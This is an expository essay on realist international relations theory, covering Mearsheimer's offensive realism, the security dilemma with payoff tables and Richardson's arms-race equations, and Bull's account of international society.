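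Much of this fits the theory. The United States expanded when it could do so easily, kept distant great powers out, and became extraordinarily safe. Mearsheimer and Byun calculate that in any given year it has been far less likely than the other great powers to be at war in its own region. The motives for expansion fit the theory less well. Settlers wanted farmland and slaveholders wanted new slave states, and they would have wanted them even if Britain had permanently guaranteed the country's frontiers. For most of the century the United States had no strong rival on land, while Germany and Japan each had several, so we can learn little from the American success about whether they were wise to attempt the same.

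As a hegemon, the United States mainly demanded that its neighbours not ally with a distant great power or give it bases. It did not usually annex them, at least after 1848, but it enforced this demand harshly. In 1901 Cuba had to accept an American right to intervene, and American troops occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934 and the Dominican Republic from 1916 to 1924. According to Byun, many historians think the main reason for these two occupations was evidence that Germany was gaining a foothold there. He also cites the historian Nancy Mitchell, who argues that Americans greatly exaggerated the German danger. If Mitchell is right, Haiti and the Dominican Republic lost their self-government for years largely because the United States misjudged Germany.

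Mearsheimer applies the same reasoning to Ukraine, and blames the Russian invasion chiefly on Western efforts to bring the country into NATO. This is probably his most disputed claim. Finland, which has a land border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, joined NATO in 2023 and Russia did not attack it, though much of the Russian army was then fighting in Ukraine.

Mearsheimer's theory does not fully explain even how a hegemon treats its neighbours. After American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Mearsheimer said that Venezuela was no threat to anyone in the United States, and attributed the action to a long-standing American allergy to left-wing governments. His theory can explain why a hegemon forbids its neighbours to host a rival's missiles, but not how much else it will forbid, which matters a good deal to those neighbours.

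### Where the argument departs from Waltz

Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree about how much an already fairly strong state gains from more power. Snyder describes their disagreement in economic terms. For Waltz, each addition to a state's power adds less security than the last, until further additions are not worth pursuing. Mearsheimer thinks the returns can increase, because a state that is well ahead finds the next conquest easier, and the final step removes its rivals altogether.

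Snyder thinks this shows that Mearsheimer's argument is missing a premise. Mearsheimer deduces from his five assumptions that great powers have aggressive intentions, but the deduction works only if they value security, relative to money, lives and everything else, much more than Waltz supposes. Mearsheimer and Waltz would then disagree about what states want, which is odd because both explain state behaviour by the structure of the international system. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, similarly argues that the assumptions of uncertainty, survival and rationality are either untenable or too weak to support the conclusion, depending on how one reads them.

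Waltz and Mearsheimer also disagree about what happens to states that expand. Waltz expects them to provoke a coalition that undoes their gains. Mearsheimer answers that such coalitions are hard to form because states are tempted to leave the fighting to others, which he calls buck-passing. France and Austria each hoped the other could handle Prussia, and Prussia beat them one at a time. (Snyder adds that Britain and Russia stood aside for a different reason, since both wanted a stronger Prussia.) In 1939 Stalin left France and Britain to deal with Hitler, and after France collapsed the following year he faced Germany without an ally on the continent.

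Mearsheimer also cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, in which the side that started the fighting won 39. This shows that aggression sometimes works. But many of those wars were against weak or isolated opponents, and winning a war does not necessarily make a state safer. Germany, for example, defeated France in 1871 and then had a resentful neighbor for the next two generations.

The evidence on bids for hegemony favours Waltz over Mearsheimer. Mearsheimer lists four potential hegemons that the United States has confronted: Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. All four are gone, three of them after losing great wars. Mearsheimer says that their leaders took calculated risks that might have succeeded, which is arguable in Germany's case. Still, a government that puts survival first should hesitate to take a gamble with this record. Mearsheimer himself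 wrote, in a 1990 article that Snyder quotes, that the costs of expansion usually exceed the benefits before a state achieves domination, a view most defensive realists would accept.

Mearsheimer's qualifications narrow the gap between the two theories further. In his account, great powers expand only when they expect to gain by it, and otherwise wait for a better moment. This makes the theory more sensible but harder to test. Germany under Bismarck stopped expanding after 1871, which Mearsheimer explains by saying that further conquest would have started a war Germany would have lost. Snyder objects that any peaceful state could be described as merely waiting for a better moment. He also notes that four of the six great powers in the book's case studies are Japan, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, "about as aggressive a collection of states as could be imagined".

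In the Athens lecture, Mearsheimer fairly objected that defensive realists have to blame domestic politics for most of the aggression in history, so their theory describes how states ought to behave rather than how they do. But he himself blames ideology or domestic politics for the American wars in Vietnam and Iraq, which he regards as strategically pointless. To his credit, he admits that such cases contradict his theory. Waltz could avoid that admission because he did not claim to explain foreign policy.

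### Can governments learn what others intend?

A government that knew its neighbour was peaceful would have much less reason to want dominance. Charles Glaser, a defensive realist, and Andrew Kydd, who studies trust using game theory, think governments can sometimes learn a good deal about each other's intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, defended this kind of view against Sebastian Rosato, who had argued that great powers' intentions are inscrutable.

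Kydd's central idea is the costly signal, an action whose drawbacks a peaceful government would accept but an aggressive one would not. Friendly speeches do not qualify, because an aggressor can make them just as easily. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million men and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. This was more convincing than a speech about peace because a leader planning to invade western Europe would have needed those forces.

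Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, and believes that 80 per cent of peaceful governments would make such a cut but only 10 per cent of aggressive ones would. If it sees the cut, its estimate of the probability that the rival is peaceful rises from 50 to about 89 per cent. If both kinds of government were equally likely to make a friendly speech, hearing one would leave the estimate at 50 per cent.

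Rosato replies that a signal reveals at most what the present leaders want, and they cannot bind their successors. In the example above, suppose that a peaceful government has a 2 per cent chance each year of giving way to an aggressive one, and ignore changes in the other direction. After twenty years the 89 per cent has fallen to about 59, not far above where it started. In 1994, for example, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons left on its soil, and Boris Yeltsin's Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Twenty years later Vladimir Putin seized Crimea.

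Rosato (2021), in *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, re-examines cases that others describe as mutual trust, including Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906 and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. Rosato concludes that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security. They may well have, but at the end of the first period Britain withdrew its last regular garrisons from Canada, leaving the country almost defenceless against a much stronger neighbour. Britain did this partly because it needed the forces elsewhere, but it still relied heavily on American restraint, and the United States did not invade.

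Rosato is right about successors, but some signals outlast the people who send them. Although Putin did not inherit Gorbachev's intentions, Moscow's tanks had already left Germany when he took power, so Russia's 2022 attack on Ukraine started far to the east of the old front line. A promise can lapse overnight, whereas an army needs years to restore the divisions it disbanded and the bases it gave up, and its neighbours can see it doing so.

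### How much uncertainty the argument needs

Rosato's argument supports Waltz's point that even a small chance of meeting an aggressor justifies caution. To justify a bid for dominance, a government has to compare the risk of staying as it is with the risk of trying. Suppose it estimates a 10 per cent chance that its rivals will destroy it over the next thirty years if it stays as it is, and a 30 per cent chance that a bid for regional hegemony would end in defeat and occupation. The bid is then a mistake even if success would make the country perfectly safe. If *r* is the risk of staying put, *f* the risk that the bid ends in ruin and *s* the risk that remains after success, a state that cares only about survival should try for hegemony only if *f* + (1 − *f*)*s* is less than *r*. Uncertainty about others' intentions keeps *r* above zero, but Mearsheimer's argument requires *r* to exceed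 the risk of trying, which is a much stronger claim. Nuclear weapons make that claim less plausible because they lower *r* for any state that has them and raise *f* for anyone who attacks such a state.

The history of great-power war also suggests that uncertainty about intentions is not the main cause of war. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, counts nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945, according to the summary in India's World, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. Governments were as unsure of one another's intentions in 1950 as in 1850, but weapons and the number of great powers had changed, and those changes are more likely to explain the difference.

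The inequality is easiest to satisfy when the victim is weak, because *f* is then close to zero. In the nineteenth century, the United States expanded mostly against weak opponents. But a weak victim usually poses little threat, so conquering it makes the conqueror only slightly safer, unless its land, people or position would help a more serious rival. Offensive realism is therefore much more convincing about weak states that are strategically valuable than about others.

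### Mearsheimer on artificial intelligence

Mearsheimer has said he does not expect AI to change any of this. In *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong*, an interview for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Liu, Zhao and Yang (2024) asked him whether AI could alter the tragedy of great-power politics. He answered that states would still have no "night watchman" to protect them, and that "as long as you don't have a higher authority, AI doesn't matter". He conceded that AI could significantly affect how states compete, as nuclear weapons had.

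Mearsheimer held to this in Athens in June 2026, when a student asked whether modern technology, including drones and AI, could help small states against large ones. He replied that only nuclear weapons had fundamentally affected relations between great powers since 1800, that he saw nothing today with a comparable effect, and that great powers would continue to dominate the system. A few weeks earlier, though, he had named AI among the technologies that China would turn into military power, and said the United States had been crazy to help China grow rich enough to develop them.

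Mearsheimer's answer in 2024 shows only that AI would not create a world government, which few people had claimed it would. It does not settle whether AI could make one state much stronger than all the others. *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* allows for that possibility, since he grants there that a state able to disarm its nuclear rivals could dominate the world.

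## How defensive measures become threats

Mearsheimer's great powers alarm each other because they seek dominance, even if they want it only to be safe. But two governments that only want to keep what they have can also end up arming against each other, because the steps each takes to protect itself leave the other more exposed. This is called the security dilemma, and structural realists need it, or something like it, to explain how anarchy could produce rivalry among states that don't want to conquer anyone.

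### From Butterfield and Herz to Jervis

Two scholars described the dilemma in the first years of the Cold War. One was Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge historian, whose lecture at the University of Notre Dame was published as *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950). He said that people see only the enemy's sins during a war, but that historians long afterwards often find that "one half-right that was perhaps too wilful" had clashed with another that was perhaps too proud, and that both sides had been caught in a terrible predicament. Butterfield thought an ordinary amount of greed and wilfulness was enough to make some situations unmanageable, though he did not think everyone was innocent.

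John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950). He starts from groups living in anarchy. Each worries that others may attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to escape theirs. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since nobody can ever feel entirely safe, the "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" continues.

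Herz and Butterfield explained the source of the trouble differently. According to Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Herz thought fear came from the situation itself, in which groups must kill or perish. Butterfield stressed that people cannot enter into the fear that others have of them. They know that they mean no harm, and can't see how anyone could think otherwise. Wheeler's *To put oneself into the other fellow's place* reports that Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming this mutual suspicion, while Herz was less pessimistic.

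The most influential version of the security dilemma came from the American political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it is much stronger in some circumstances than in others. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but states have few defensive measures that harmless. Before 1914 Britain needed a large navy to protect its imports, and the same navy could cut off anyone else's trade. British ministers pointed out that a victory at sea would not help them capture Berlin, while a stronger German fleet could expose Britain to invasion. They tended to forget that Germany's colonies and merchant ships were vulnerable to the Royal Navy in any quarrel.

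States also seek safety by controlling land outside their borders. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new region to guard to protect the gateways of India, which kept moving further from India. Metternich, the Austrian chancellor, held that great powers had a duty to supervise the governments of smaller states, whose mistakes at home might disturb their neighbours. Whether a power takes over a buffer zone out of greed or fear makes little difference to the people who live there.

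### One turn of the cycle

Suppose country A shares a long border with country B and fears that B may attack some day. A raises two armoured divisions, which its ministers intend to keep at home unless B invades.

B can count the tanks but cannot tell why A bought them. Booth and Wheeler argue that this is because most weapons are useful for both attack and defence, and because no government can fully know what another is thinking. B may make an enemy by treating a frightened neighbour as hostile, or lose a war by treating a hostile one as frightened. Suppose B decides not to risk losing a war and raises two divisions of its own.

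A's ministers know that A is peaceful and assume that B knows it too, so they see no innocent reason for B to buy tanks. As Jervis puts it, they take the other side's objection as proof that it is aggressive. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally added that only burglars need fear a law against burglary. Neither man seems to have considered that the Soviet government might sincerely fear the alliance. Reasoning the same way, A orders more tanks, and the next round begins with both sides better armed and more suspicious of each other.

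Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, noticed a gap in this explanation. If B can't tell why A is arming, A's tanks give B no information, and B's opinion of A should not change. The explanation therefore seems to depend on governments making a logical mistake when they assume the worst. Glaser credits Andrew Kydd with the missing step, which is that B's opinion can worsen without any such mistake if B thinks A might feel safe.

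A greedy state is one that would like to expand even when it is perfectly safe. Suppose B initially puts the chance that A is greedy at 20 per cent. A greedy A would certainly buy tanks, while a peaceful A would buy them only if it were afraid of B, which B thinks is 50 per cent likely. When A buys tanks, B should raise its estimate that A is greedy from 20 to 33 per cent. The estimate would have stayed at 20 per cent if B had been sure that a peaceful A would be afraid, and risen to 100 if B had shared Acheson's view that no peaceful country could be afraid of it.

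If each side goes through four such rounds, both will think the other 80 per cent likely to be greedy, though neither is. Sensible governments would give less weight to the later rounds, since even a peaceful state has good reason to be afraid once an arms race has begun. But by then the early rounds may already have made each side suspicious of the other.

If B only matches A's two divisions, A loses its brief advantage but, as Glaser points out, is not necessarily less safe than at the start. For A to be less safe, something else has to change. B may now think worse of A, the new weapons may make a surprise attack easier for both countries, or B may feel exposed and want a strip of A's territory as a buffer. Even if none of this happens, both countries have spent money on tanks without becoming safer.

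### Two payoff tables

Two simple games show how much depends on what governments want. The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare alone, and the others then go hungry. In Jervis's version, the stag is mutual disarmament and the hare is a stock of weapons. In the tables below, each pair of numbers gives A's result and then B's, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst.

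**Stag hunt**

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The tables differ only in which outcome a country likes best. In the stag hunt, each country most wants both to hold back, and it arms only because it fears that the other will. Reassurance may therefore help a great deal, because A should hold back if it is confident enough that B will too. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country most wants to be the only one with weapons. Reassurance does not help in this case because A does better by arming whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B arms.

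How confident A must be that B will hold back depends on what would happen if A were wrong. If we treat the numbers as measures of value, A should hold back whenever it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If being caught unarmed would mean conquest, worth −8 to A instead of 1, that threshold rises to 91 per cent. Jervis concludes that, other things being equal, a world of small states would suffer more from anarchy than a world of large ones, because small states have less room for error. After 1815 Britain, protected by the Channel, could wait to see what a troublemaker on the Continent intended, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not.

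Governments can also leave the best outcome out of their calculations. In a 1903 memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, the British army compared the results if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did. It favoured building. Jervis notes that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

Cooperation is easier to sustain when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated. Suppose each side holds back until the other arms, and then arms permanently. A country that arms first gains one point in that round (4 instead of 3) but loses one in every later round (2 instead of 3), so a government that cares enough about the future will hold back. Jervis therefore recommends allowing inspections and dividing a large bargain into many small ones, so that cheating at any step gains little. This works only if there will be later rounds,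 which a successful invasion would prevent.

Glaser adds that even a government without greed may not be playing a stag hunt. If its neighbour is greedy, it would be safer with that neighbour disarmed or made smaller, so its best outcome is to arm alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A government that does not know what its neighbour wants may therefore not know which game it is playing.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

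The tables show a single choice, but arms races go on for years. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who also pioneered the calculation of weather forecasts, described them in the 1930s with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here *x* is the amount of arms A has, *y* is the amount B has, and *dx/dt* and *dy/dt* are the rates at which these amounts are changing. *k* measures how strongly A reacts to each unit of B's arms, and *a* measures how much the burden of paying for its own arms slows A's buildup. *g* is A's grievance or ambition, which would lead it to arm even if B had no weapons. The corresponding numbers for B are *l*, *b* and *h*.

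Suppose *a* and *b* are 1, *g* and *h* are 10, *k* and *l* are 0.5, and both countries start with no arms. Each country at first adds arms at a rate of 10 units a year. When both have 10 units, fear adds 5 to that yearly rate, grievance adds 10 and cost subtracts 10, so each country's arms grow by only 5 units a year. At 20 units each, the three effects cancel out and the race stops.

If *k* and *l* are 0.9, arms are still growing at 8 units a year when both sides have reached 20, and growth stops only at 100. Reactions less than twice as strong thus produce five times as many weapons. If *k* and *l* are 1.1, fear always adds more arms than cost removes. At 100 units each, arms are growing at 20 a year, twice as fast as at the start, and the growth never stops. When grievances are positive, as they are here, the race settles only if *k* times *l* is less than *a* times *b*, that is, if the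 two countries' reactions to each other are weaker than the restraint imposed by cost.

Negative values of *g* and *h* represent goodwill instead of grievance. With *k* and *l* still at 1.1 and *g* and *h* at −10, the two countries' arms grow without limit if both start with more than 100 units each, but they disarm completely if both start with fewer. The same two countries can go either way, as in the stag hunt, depending on where they begin.

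Richardson described the equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think. The states in them do not look ahead, bargain, find allies or run out of money. The equations also leave out geography and the difference between a fort and a bomber. Because they do not represent war, they cannot be used to predict whether an arms race will end in one.

For the security dilemma, the model's most serious omission is a rival that exploits weakness, because B always arms less when A does. In the example that settled at 20, if A's grievance falls to zero while B's stays at 10, A's arms drop to about 7 and B's to about 13, although the only change for B is that it has less to fear. If B had been waiting for A to weaken, it would have armed faster instead, and *l* would have been negative. Richardson made *k* and *l* positive, and so assumed that both rivals arm out of fear.

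### When attack is easier than defence

Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on two conditions. One is the offence-defence balance. The offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its land than to protect one's own, and the defence has the advantage when protecting one's own is easier.

The offense-defense balance affects arms races through cost. If A buys a hundred tanks and B can offset them with anti-tank weapons at a tenth of the price, B's reply is small, A's next one is smaller, and the exchange dies out. In Richardson's model, this means the reaction coefficients *k* and *l* are low. If each dollar spent on attack takes more than a dollar to offset, the replies get larger.

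The balance between offence and defence also affects crises, because it determines how much a state gains by striking first. If the first strike will probably decide the war, even a government that wants peace has reason to attack once it thinks war is likely, and it knows that its opponent is thinking the same. A frightened government will instead strengthen its defences if attacking would mean losing its army, and this does not make its neighbour less safe.

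Geography strongly affects the balance between attack and defence, since anything that slows attackers or exposes them as they cross it helps the defender. Jervis observes that when the defence is strong, fairly small states can hold off larger ones or make conquest not worthwhile. The balance therefore matters more to a weak state than to a strong one, because a great power may survive, and even do well, when attack has the advantage.

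Governments can sometimes shift the balance toward defense by agreement. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. The Japanese navy was too small to win far from home, and the American navy would have had to cross an ocean without strong bases at the other end. Each country was safer at home, but the Philippines, then an American colony, was still open to a Japanese invasion.

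### Telling defensive weapons from offensive ones

Jervis's other condition is differentiation, which is whether other states can distinguish defensive weapons and postures from offensive ones. A line of forts with fixed guns and a small garrison can stop an invader but cannot be used to invade another country. If a country can protect itself with forces like these, it can become safer without making its neighbours less safe, and the dilemma nearly disappears. Peaceful states can recognise one another by the weapons they buy. They also get some warning of aggression, because a state that plans to attack has to buy offensive weapons first.

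At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, many delegates doubted that anyone could draw a line between offensive and defensive weapons. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". In 1973 Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, to cover its attack on Israeli forces across the Suez Canal. Russia and China have long argued that American missile defences could also support an attack, by protecting the United States from whatever missiles its enemies had left after an American first strike. The best answer to Madariaga came from Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, who said that even without a sharp line, practical people could see that some weapons lay well to one side of it. Most delegates agreed that heavy tanks and heavy mobile guns were especially useful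 to an attacker.

Peaceful states sometimes want offensive weapons too. They may need them to recover land lost at the start of a war, to deter an attack by threatening a counter-attack, or to keep a promise to defend another state. After 1918 France had allies in eastern Europe that it could help only by invading Germany, and an army able to do that would have threatened Germany whatever France intended. A guarantee to a weak state can therefore worsen the security dilemma between strong ones.

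### Jervis's four worlds

Combining the two conditions gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces for attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: bombers on open airfields | A milder dilemma: forts backed by mobile guns, or missiles in hardened silos |
| **Forces for attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible: missile submarines that an enemy can find | Doubly stable: missile submarines that nobody can find |

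Two countries would be in the doubly dangerous world if each kept its nuclear bombers in the open on a few airfields. The same bombers could attack or retaliate, so a peaceful government and an aggressive one would buy the same aircraft. Whichever country struck first could destroy the other's bombers on the ground, so both governments would be tempted to strike first in a crisis. Jervis suggests that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their forces were.

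Jervis thinks most periods of history have been closest to the world in which defence has the advantage but defensive forces look like offensive ones. Fortresses were usually supported by armies with mobile guns that could also attack, so neighbours learned little about a state's intentions from its choice of weapons. Still, they could react slowly because defence had the advantage. Nuclear missiles in hardened silos fit this description if each carries one warhead. If it takes two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo, an attacker who fires a hundred missiles destroys only fifty and is worse off than before. If each missile carries ten warheads, the same hundred can destroy five hundred silos, and striking first becomes attractive.

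Jervis could offer only a hypothetical case of a world in which attack has the advantage but looks different from defence. In it, both sides keep their nuclear missiles in submarines, and anti-submarine forces become very good at finding those submarines. A government could show that it was peaceful by not building such forces. But it might want them anyway, so that the safety of its cities didn't depend only on the enemy's fear of retaliation, and it might not see why this would worry the other side.

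If nobody can find the submarines, both countries are in the doubly stable world. One side's submarine missiles do not threaten the other's submarines, so neither has to respond when the other builds more. Jervis added that such missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy most military targets. The American ones became accurate enough around 1990, when the Trident II entered service. Submarines are therefore still reassuring to a rival that also relies on submarines, but much less so to a rival with missiles in silos.

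Before 1914, Europe's generals believed that attack had the advantage, and Jervis treats the period as the nearest historical case to the doubly dangerous world. But trenches and machine guns favoured the defence so heavily that, he says, the powers could have lived in the doubly stable world if they had understood their weapons. Governments can badly misjudge weapons, so the danger depends partly on what they believe about them.

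### When concessions calm and when they encourage

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compared two explanations of how governments get into wars by mistake. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes another and expects better behaviour, but the other becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first state concludes that it was too mild, and tries again. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions and expects gratitude, but the other takes them as a sign of weakness and demands more. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare teaching handout on the book, points out that the opponent in the deterrence model also makes a mistake. When the first state finally decides to stand firm, the opponent no longer believes its warnings and goes too far.

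Suppose A moves its tanks a hundred kilometres back from the border. If B had been arming from fear, it now has less need for its own tanks, because A would find it harder to invade. If B had been hoping to take a province from A, it now has a better chance. B's first reply may not show which kind of state it is, because a greedy B also has reason to welcome the withdrawal and talk about peace.

According to the handout, concessions are riskier when the other state knows it is an aggressor, when it knows its claims are not legitimate, and when it is strong enough to think its threats produced the result. They are also riskier when they give up something, such as a fortified mountain border, whose loss makes the next demand easier to enforce. A state that does not realise it is being aggressive is a harder case. It may see firmness as unprovoked hostility, so conciliation may be safer.

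In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera separates spirals in which governments misjudge how others will respond, or don't see what others care about, from those in which they make no mistake. In the latter, a government may know that its measures threaten a neighbour and will probably provoke a hostile response, but see no other way to be safe.

Suppose, for example, that standing firm against a frightened rival would do a country 10 units of harm, through a needless arms race, and that being soft on a greedy one would do it 40, through lost territory. The country should then stand firm whenever it thinks the chance that its rival is greedy is above 20 per cent. A government that is 70 per cent sure its rival is only frightened would therefore stand firm, knowing that it was probably making things worse.

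A can avoid this problem if it finds measures that reassure a frightened B without tempting a greedy one. It could keep its minefields and anti-tank weapons but give up the bridging equipment that an invading army would need. Around 1960 some American analysts even argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened silos, because Soviet leaders would then have less reason to fire them early in a crisis. Measures like these require defence to be both effective and recognisable as defence, which is why Jervis's two conditions matter so much for diplomacy.

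### Would peaceful states have anything to fear?

Glaser's 1997 restatement focuses on motives. The usual words "aggressive" and "expansionist" fail to distinguish between two reasons for wanting territory, greed and insecurity. A state may have either, both or neither. If it has neither, it poses no threat. If it is insecure but not greedy, restraint should calm it. If it is greedy and feels secure, Glaser thinks unilateral concessions are always a mistake. If it is both greedy and insecure, restraint makes expansion easier but also gives the state less reason to want it, so expansion could become more or less likely. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, applies the distinction to China and Russia. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but the right policy towards an insecure one is less simple.

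Randall Schweller argued in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996) that the security dilemma explains much less than its proponents suppose. If every state wanted only security, he reasoned, none would have anything to fear from the others. States that arm against a greedy state are responding to a real threat, not a misunderstanding. He concluded that greedy states, not the security dilemma, cause conflict.

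Like Waltz, Glaser replies that uncertainty about motives is enough, but he adds that the means of defence must also threaten others. This answers much of the objection, but Schweller is right that the fear must have a source. In the earlier example, B began with a 20 per cent estimate that A was greedy. Had the estimate been zero, no number of tanks would have raised it. Governments put it above zero because there have been real conquerors, so the security dilemma partly extends the fear caused by greedy states to relations between states that are not greedy.

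Schweller's argument does not answer Glaser's further point that A may be in danger even if it knows for certain that B wants only to be safe. If B is afraid of A, it may attack to become safer. The dilemma would end only if each knew that the other was neither greedy nor afraid of it. How much this remaining fear matters depends on the offence-defence balance. If each country's bombers stood in the open, exposed to a first strike, two entirely peaceful governments could still go to war out of fear. But when an attack would fail against dug-in defenders, a frightened state gains nothing by striking first, and peaceful states that knew each other well would, as Schweller says, have little to fear.

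## The case for international society and the realist answer

Jervis and Glaser argue that states can gain safety from certain kinds of weapons and from what governments can learn about each other's motives. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull argues that states also get some safety from rules. He says that states without a common government still keep most of their agreements, recognise one another's sovereignty and justify their conduct by common rules, and that this affects what they do. If he is right, a weak state has some protection besides its own strength and its allies.

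### Order among people without rulers

Bull begins with the claim that people in any society need some protection from violence, some confidence that others will keep their promises, and possessions that nobody is constantly trying to take. Governments usually provide these things, but some peoples have managed without a government. The Nuer of southern Sudan, as the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described them in the 1930s, had no courts or police. If one man killed another, the victim's relatives had to avenge him themselves, but this self-help followed rules. Custom determined who could take revenge and how many cattle would end the matter, and a mediator with no power to give orders would urge both families to accept the payment.

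Bull thinks states live in a similar way. He names five institutions of their society: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war, and the special role of the great powers. By institutions he means settled practices, not organisations. He includes war because states claim that only they may wage it, and expect each other to have a reason for starting a war and to observe some limits in fighting it.

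Most of the rules attract little attention because states keep them. India and Pakistan have an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, even though they have fought each other in that time. Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, has the sole right to license fishing in an area of sea larger than France. It could not stop a determined fleet from fishing there, but foreign companies still pay for licences, which are among its government's main sources of income.

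Governments that break a rule usually offer an excuse. Bull thought that even a false excuse was significant, because a government that offers one admits that it owes others an explanation in terms they share. An excuse can also limit what a government can do. In October 1956 Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt, so that they could claim to be landing at the Suez Canal to separate the two armies. To keep up this claim, they had to wait for the fighting to start before they openly sent an invasion fleet from Malta. By the time their troops landed, a week later, Egypt and Israel were nearly ready to stop fighting, and Britain and France were losing their stated reason for being there. American financial pressure did more to end the operation, but the delay gave that pressure time to work.

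Bull thought the struggle for power was as much a part of world politics as society was, and he did not claim that rules keep weak states safe. He thought great powers had often let weak states disappear to preserve the balance among themselves. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland in the late eighteenth century partly on this principle, each taking a share so that none would get too far ahead of the others. The rules of an international society can therefore help to destroy a weak state. Whether they protect one depends mainly on whether they forbid states to take each other's territory by force.

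### Who makes the rules

Realists answer that strong states write the rules. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argues that the most powerful states create and shape institutions to keep or increase their share of world power. The settlement after the First World War fits this argument well. Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, describes in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001) how the victors made new and weak European states accept duties towards their minorities. The victors took on no such duties themselves, so the treaties did not cover the Irish under British rule or black and Asian people in the United States.

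But weak states have sometimes obtained rules that strong ones did not want. Krasner himself notes that Latin American states championed non-intervention in the nineteenth century, and that the United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s. The fishing rule that Tuvalu depends on for income has a similar history. In the early 1980s the United States denied that Pacific island countries could control tuna fishing more than a few miles from shore. When Solomon Islands seized an American boat in 1984, Washington banned imports of the country's fish. Three years later it signed a treaty under which Americans pay to fish in the region.

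A realist would point out that in the meantime Kiribati had sold fishing rights to the Soviet Union, and Washington did not want Soviet ships in the islands' harbours. Likewise, the United States could safely promise non-intervention in the 1930s because no rival was then well placed to establish itself nearby. Power explains the timing of both concessions quite well, but not everything that happened afterwards, since American boats were still paying long after the Soviet Union collapsed.

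### Rules that are cheap to keep

The United States can easily afford licence fees, and realists suspect that most compliance is similarly easy. States tend to sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway, so a high rate of compliance may show only that they are careful about which treaties they sign.

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 illustrates the problem. It gave Pakistan most of the water from three rivers that reach it through Indian-controlled land. India kept to the treaty through three wars, and people often cited this as a triumph of law over hostility. But India had built little storage on those rivers, so it could not have held back much of the water for long. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India suspended the treaty.

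Bull would have accepted much of this. He thought that states obey international law largely out of habit, self-interest or fear of retaliation, and his case did not depend on their sacrificing vital interests to it. His better point is that rules change states' interests. Two governments that accept a border need fewer troops on it. Once they have sent the troops elsewhere and built railways and pipelines across it, both would lose a lot by reopening the question of where it lies. Anyone who looked only at that stage would see that respecting the border requires little sacrifice, but would miss that the governments' earlier acceptance of it is the reason.

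This answer works best for neighbours that trade a lot or can hurt each other. It is less comforting for a weak state that has something a stronger neighbour badly wants. Krasner distinguishes a "logic of appropriateness", by which rulers do what a norm requires, from a "logic of consequences", by which they do what they expect to serve their interests. He thinks rulers usually follow the logic of consequences, and do so more readily in relations between states than in domestic politics, because they answer to people at home who may not care about the international norm.

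### Competition or acceptance

Waltz denies that the similar conduct of states is evidence of shared rules. In *Theory of International Politics* (p. 128), he attributes it to competition, which also led other states to copy the Prussian general staff, and says that people often mistake this similarity for acceptance of "so-called rules of state behavior".

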